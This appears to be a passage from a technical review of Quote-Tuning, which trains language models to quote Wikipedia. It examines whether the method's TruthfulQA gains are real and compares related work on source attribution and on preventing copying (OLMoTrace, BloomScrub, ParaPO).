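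### Whether Wikipedia explains the gain

Zhang and colleagues suggest that truthfulness rose because the model now draws more on a reliable source. This is plausible. If models learn misconceptions from the web at large, training them to favour one carefully edited part of it should help. The gain doesn't seem to come from greater general ability, since scores on the general benchmarks all fell slightly.

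TruthfulQA also suits a model trained to quote Wikipedia. Lin and colleagues compare their standard of truth to the standards of scientific articles and Wikipedia. In the comments on *Gaming TruthfulQA*, a LessWrong post, a reader counted the sources listed for the answers and found that about 60% were Wikipedia pages. A model that moves closer to Wikipedia should therefore do well on this benchmark, but may gain less on questions that Wikipedia does little to answer. TruthfulQA also doesn't test long-form writing, where quotation would save readers the most checking.

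Caution accounts for just over a third of the gain in truthfulness. The share of answers that were truthful but uninformative rose from 7.6% before training to 10.3% afterwards, which makes up 2.7 of the 7.6 percentage points gained. Among informative answers alone, the truthful share also rose, from 51% to 58%. Informativeness fell by 2.5 points, but if the model had only stopped giving informative answers to some questions it used to get wrong, that share would have reached 52% at most. However, the judge also counts hedged answers like the one about Einstein as informative, and nobody has measured how many of the improvements are of this kind.

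The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) separates caution from accuracy more cleanly. One of its tests uses questions drawn from Wikipedia pages and counts refusals separately from wrong answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused 83% of these questions and got 48% of the others wrong. Running this test before and after Quote-Tuning would be more informative than TruthfulQA, because the answers are in the corpus that the model learned to quote.

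Errors in TruthfulQA's reference answers add further doubt. In *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), researchers rechecked all the questions and updated 238 entries, or 29%, because correct answers were missing or out of date. Lin and colleagues had estimated from outside checks that people would dispute only 6 to 7% of the reference answers. These errors affect both models' scores, so they probably add noise more than they favor the trained model.

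In January 2025, *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* introduced a version of the benchmark with two options per question. Models that see all the options of the old version together can sometimes find the right one by picking the odd one out. This shouldn't have affected Llama 2's MC1 and MC2 scores, because the standard software that Zhang and colleagues used scores each option separately. A bias towards certain wording would matter more.

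The wording of the new version still contains clues to the correct answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a small model to choose between the two options without seeing the question, which it did correctly 83% of the time. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, reached 68.9% with a simple classifier that used only six features, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

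Training that changed a model's style could therefore raise its score without making it better at telling true from false. The judges might give higher scores for the same clues, since their training data includes the reference answers. There is no direct evidence that this happened with Quote-Tuning. Hedging, the change visible in the Einstein example, is also a weak clue, since removing it lowered the classifier's accuracy by less than one point. Namjoo and colleagues released a subset of 476 pairs on which their classifier does barely better than chance. Running both versions of Llama 2 on this subset would show how much of the multiple-choice gain remains.

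Even if the gain is real, it might not come from quotation. Zhang and colleagues don't report QUIP-Scores for the TruthfulQA answers, so it isn't known whether the model quoted more in them. Its answer about the sun is 45 characters long and contains only 21 overlapping 25-character strings. It differs by a single word from the answer the model gave before Quote-Tuning, so it looks more like a corrected fact than a recited passage.

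The most useful control would be a model trained in the same way to quote a less reliable corpus, such as Reddit. If Wikipedia's reliability explains the gain in truthfulness, that model should gain less or even become less truthful. If it improved as much, something else about the training would have to be the cause. An easier test would be to run best-of-32 reranking on TruthfulQA, since this increases quotation without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues tried neither, and tested only one trained model on the benchmark.

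In 2023, Weller and colleagues found that answers with high QUIP-Scores contained fewer hallucinations, but they tested models that had not been trained to score well, so the finding may not hold for models that have. Such training can reward a model for spelling out names and adding stock phrases, which could make a high score a weaker sign of accuracy. Checking the trained model's answers for hallucinations in each score band, as Weller and colleagues did in 2023, would show whether the relationship still holds.

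## What a match proves, and training against copying, 2025 to 2026

A match in the Data Portrait does not show which page a string came from or whether that page is right. If the model has joined several matching fragments with its own words, the result may differ in meaning from all of the sources.

Short matches are especially weak evidence. In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile for strings from stories written by Tulu 3 8B, a chat model based on Llama 3.1. They found 97.4% of the five-token strings but 7.5% of the 11-token strings. QUIP-Score's strings are closer in length to the five-token ones, though fewer of them match by coincidence in the Pile's Wikipedia portion, which is much smaller than the whole Pile.

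### The "monkey's uncle" answer

In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the question was where the saying "monkey's uncle" came from. Before Quote-Tuning, Llama 2 dated it to the mid-to-late 19th century and offered two theories, one being that it had been a racial slur in minstrel shows. That answer scored 33.0. After Quote-Tuning, the model dated the phrase to the "late 19th or early 20th century" and said its exact meaning was unclear, and this answer scored 52.9.

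According to the reference passage from Wikipedia, the phrase dates from after the 1925 Scopes Trial over the teaching of evolution, and creationists first used it sarcastically. The trained model's date is more vague than wrong, since 1925 is arguably early in the 20th century. But the answer leaves out the trial and the creationists, which are the explanation.

Stock phrases probably account for much of the 20-point gain. "Late 19th or early 20th century" (31 characters) and "various parts of the English-speaking world" (43 characters) surely occur in many Wikipedia articles on other subjects. The date can therefore count as a quotation even if no article about this saying gives it.

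A model could quote the right page exactly and still be wrong. The reference says the phrase first appeared at the trial, then cites an example from an Ohio newspaper of 8 February 1925, five months before the trial began. Although the reference comes from Wikipedia, it scores only 69.6. Zhang and colleagues attribute such mismatches to text processing and different versions of the pages, so a missing match doesn't prove that a passage came from elsewhere.

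Statements also go out of date. In the *Grey's Anatomy* example, the trained model's output corrected the 14th season's premiere date and scored 79.4, but it also described the season as "currently ongoing". The season had ended in 2018. Wikipedia's editors can update such a sentence, but the model keeps the version it memorized.

Zhang and colleagues describe their work as a feasibility test of whether training can increase quotation and whether the increase carries over to other tasks and models. They leave the length, completeness and usefulness of quotations to future work, and suggest that separate software could attach a source to each one. They also argue that the quotations must be relevant because the answers containing them score well for quality. But those scores are averages over whole answers, and a quoted phrase can fit its sentence without supporting the claim.

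### Whether quotation saves time

Zhang and colleagues report no test of whether people check the trained model's answers faster or more accurately.

The closest evidence comes from *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024), in which 31 people evaluated seven systems' answers to 480 questions. In one system, GPT-4 built its answers from word-for-word quotations of retrieved passages, with quotation marks and citations. On average, 82% of the words were inside quotations, and a quotation was 14.5 words long. When GPT-4 paraphrased these answers, people took over 40% longer to decide whether the sources supported each sentence. They took three times as long for some of the answers that departed furthest from their sources.

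This is good evidence that quotation can make checking easier, but the readers knew which words were quotations and where they came from, and an answer from a quote-tuned model shows neither. Worledge and colleagues also found that people rated the quoted answers less useful than freer ones. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system joined four quotations about the films and directors but left out the answer, which was "no".

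### Other ways to make answers checkable

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) supplies the missing source by matching answers from the open OLMo models against the models' entire training data, about 4.6 trillion tokens. The program finds the longest word-for-word matches, keeps the most distinctive ones, and shows up to ten documents for each, often with a link to the original web page. This took 4.46 seconds on average for answers of about 458 tokens.

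To choose the distinctive matches, the program multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products. This favors long matches with rare words, so "late 19th or early 20th century" would probably rank low. Finding the documents that contain a match takes far more storage than checking whether a match exists. The OLMoTrace server keeps its index on 40 terabytes of disks, while the Data Portrait of the much smaller Pile takes 27 gigabytes.

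Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as supporting evidence or citations. The training data includes unreliable web pages, and a sentence may mean something different in its original context. Exact matching also fails when names change, so OLMoTrace did poorly when *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how highly each method ranked the true source.

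Another approach is to train the model to name its sources from memory. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues gave each training document an identifier and taught a 1.1-billion-parameter model to cite it. They used 100,000 short documents about invented people. When the identifier followed every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those correct answers.

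Real documents proved harder in *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and newly invented documents, with titles as identifiers. Adding only the title to each document gave a 7-billion-parameter model a citation precision of 2.4% on questions about scientific papers. Also training it on generated questions and answers that linked facts to titles raised precision to 32.6%. The improved model's precision was between 24% and 33% across all four tests, so most of its citations still failed.

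They also found that the improved model picked the right title for an invented document 73% of the time when given a passage from it, but only 54% when given a question and the model's own answer. Errors in the answers may explain some of the difference, but exact wording still seems to make a source easier to identify. Training a model both to quote and to name titles might therefore work better than either alone.

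A model can also quote from pages that a search system has just retrieved, in which case the source is already known. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, used DPO to train models to prefer answers that copy heavily from a supplied passage. One of the measures they used to select those answers also addresses QUIP-Score's weak preference for long quotations. For an answer of $|A|$ tokens with copied fragments of lengths $|f|$, they calculate

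$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|,\qquad \text{density}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_f |f|^2$$

If 20 tokens of a 40-token answer are copied, coverage is 0.5 whether they form one run or several. Density is 10 if they form a single run, but 2.5 if they form four runs of five.

Trained on 365 samples, their version of Llama 3 8B reached 92.8% accuracy on FaithEval, compared with 80.2% for an earlier method that used 18,000. In this test, the supplied passages contradict common knowledge and the correct answer is whatever the passage says, so the result shows that the model follows its source even when the source is false. A reader would at least have the passage at hand, whereas a quote-tuned model doesn't provide one.

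A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no replication of Quote-Tuning and no use of it on current models. The newest models in the published tests date from 2024. It is therefore unknown how much the method would add to a current model, or whether developers with good retrieval would want it.

### BloomScrub

Zhang and colleagues give privacy and copyright as their reasons for quoting only from trusted, public sources. They add that copyrighted material needs proper attribution. Even Wikipedia's license requires credit, which the trained model does not give.

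Four of the paper's five authors next worked on preventing quotation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, introduced BloomScrub, which removes long quotations from an answer before the user sees it. They focused on the worst case because a single long copied passage can lead to a lawsuit, even if a model rarely copies. BloomScrub works as follows:

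1. The model writes an answer.
2. A program looks up all the answer's character 25-grams in a Bloom filter built from the protected texts. It joins consecutive hits into longer quotations, so 26 hits in a row make a quotation of 50 characters.
3. If any quotation reaches a set limit, such as 50 characters, a second model rewrites the answer, with the quotations listed in its instructions.
4. The program checks the new version and repeats the process up to a fixed number of times. If a long quotation still remains, the system can decline to answer.

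Quote-Tuning uses the same lookup to reward quotation. Because a Bloom filter has no false negatives, the program can't miss an exact quotation of 25 characters or more from the protected texts. A false positive only causes an unnecessary rewrite or refusal.

For the tests, Zhang, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the news articles they wanted to protect, so it probably copied them far more than an ordinary model would. They then gave it the opening of each article to continue. The table shows the longest overlap, in characters, between the model's text and the real continuation anywhere in each dataset. The last column gives scores on factual questions about the *New York Times* articles.

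| Method | *New York Times* | CNN and Daily Mail | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 | 47.9 |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 | 44.2 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0 |
| R-CAD | 291 | 218 | 47.9 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 | – |

Telling the model not to copy did not improve the worst case. MemFree blocks any token that would complete a forbidden string, but this can leave a copied sentence mostly intact, with one word slightly changed. R-CAD retrieves the protected article and lowers the probability of text that resembles it, which sometimes produced nonsense or words run together. BloomScrub rewrites the whole answer, and this barely reduced performance on the factual questions.

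Without refusals, 10.9% of BloomScrub's answers on the *New York Times* data still contained a match of more than 50 characters, so removing the last of these matches meant refusing about one request in nine. Refusing to answer because of a long name that nobody could sensibly reword protects nobody, yet many of the remaining matches included such names. One example is "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is 62 characters long.

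BloomScrub's guarantee covers only word-for-word copying from texts in the filter. Zhang, Yu and colleagues stress that a close paraphrase may still infringe copyright, so removing quotations is necessary but not sufficient.

### ParaPO

With ParaPO, Chen and colleagues changed the model instead of editing its output. The method is nearly the reverse of Quote-Tuning. A larger model paraphrases web passages that the target model has memorized, and DPO then trains the target model to make each paraphrase more likely than the original. The training set has 16,000 pairs of originals and paraphrases.

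On Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced regurgitation, the unwanted reproduction of training text. Chen and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of passages from books and web pages and counted how often its continuation largely matched the original. The rate fell from 15.6% to 1.6% for books and from 33.4% to 21.6% for web pages. In creative writing, copying of 11-token strings fell from 17.3% to 12.9%.

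The model also lost most of its ability to quote when asked. Chen and colleagues found that its success rate at quoting the openings of well-known public-domain books and poems fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. Its scores for knowledge, mathematics and reasoning dropped by about three to five points. Qwen2.5 7B's recall fell less, from 31.0% to 12.5%, and its other scores changed little.

To preserve wanted quotations, they trained a version of Tulu 3 8B with a switch in the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's message. When the prompt allowed copying, the original passage was the better answer in the pair, and when it discouraged copying, the paraphrase was. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's general abilities. The results, in percent, were as follows:

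| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web copying | Creative-writing overlap | Recall of famous texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.9 | 8.7 | 28.0 |
| Original, told not to copy | 16.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 |
| ParaPO without a switch | 15.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| ParaPO, copying allowed | 16.1 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| ParaPO, copying discouraged | 7.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

When copying was allowed, recall was almost unchanged, so the training had not erased the memorized text. Discouraging copying worked much better after this training than before it, but the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 23.9%, from 32.8% for the original model. Chen and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters, although larger models memorize more.

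### Quoting by source and on request

ParaPO's training passages came from web pages, but it also reduced copying from books, so the tendency to copy seems to be partly general. Training a model to quote Wikipedia might therefore also make it more likely to recite novels or news articles. Zhang and colleagues didn't test for this, but running Chen and colleagues' book test on Llama 2 before and after Quote-Tuning would show whether it happens.

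Some evidence suggests that training can treat sources separately. Chen and colleagues also tried unlearning, which trains a model to forget a chosen set of texts. It cut Llama 3.1's copying from the chosen books to almost nothing but barely changed the overlap in creative writing. The 2023 prompting experiments also suggest that models already associate different sources with different wording.

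Neither training method makes quotation depend on both the source and the request. Quote-Tuning rewards quotation from a chosen source but never shows the model when quotation is unwanted, such as when a user asks for an original story. ParaPO's switch responds to the request but treats all sources alike. With copying allowed, the model still reproduced web pages at a rate of 16.1%, and with copying discouraged, it lost much of its recall of poems and books that anyone may quote.

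Developers could combine Quote-Tuning with training against copying, since both use DPO. The better answer in a pair would be the one that quotes Wikipedia more without quoting protected texts when the prompt asks for support from Wikipedia, and the one that copies less from any source when it asks for original writing. Some passages would remain ambiguous, because Wikipedia quotes newspapers and books. BloomScrub could check the finished answers for long quotations from protected texts, and if a license changed, developers could update its filter without retraining the model.
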